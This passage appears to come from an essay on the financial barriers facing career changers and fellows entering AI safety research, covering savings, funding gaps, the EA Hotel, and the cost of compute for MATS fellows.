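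Accounts by career changers show the same differences. In *Deco's Quick takes*, Deco, a 36-year-old software engineer who lost a job, could look for more useful work thanks to generous severance pay and savings. *Stop Applying And Get To Work* encourages people to start doing safety work without waiting for a job, but only if they have enough money to fall back on. Its author had stayed at the EA Hotel, which makes savings last longer by offering free or cheap food and lodging to people working on such problems. However, the hotel urgently needed money and expected to run out within months. At least three of the experienced professionals in *New talent is coming to AI safety* had left well-paid jobs while supporting families.

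*Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026) describes a freelance web designer's attempt to enter the field. Readers discussed whether the field was selecting people who could tolerate uncertainty. One thought this might be partly appropriate, since so many safety organisations depend on a small number of donors. A researcher who can't cope with a late grant may indeed struggle in a small nonprofit. But people with a year's savings can tolerate uncertainty more easily than people with a month's, and savings aren't evidence of research ability.

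A fellow who goes home during a gap without an extension may live on much less, but may also waste more of the time. Kane returned to Cape Town for a while during his extension because he wanted some stability while he and his co-author finished a paper. He says he could count the AI safety researchers in his country on two hands. At MATS, casual conversations over dinner had saved him from two projects that other people were already working on.

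Research may also be too expensive to continue. Before MATS, Kane assumed he could pay for his own experiments out of a salary, but he now thinks this is largely impossible. Each fellow in his cohort had a compute budget of $1,000 a week, and he and his teammate needed another $3,000. A few fellows who trained models by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, spent more than $40,000 in three months. Even at $1,000 a week for compute and $800 for living costs, the fellow with $9,600 would run out of money in just over five weeks.
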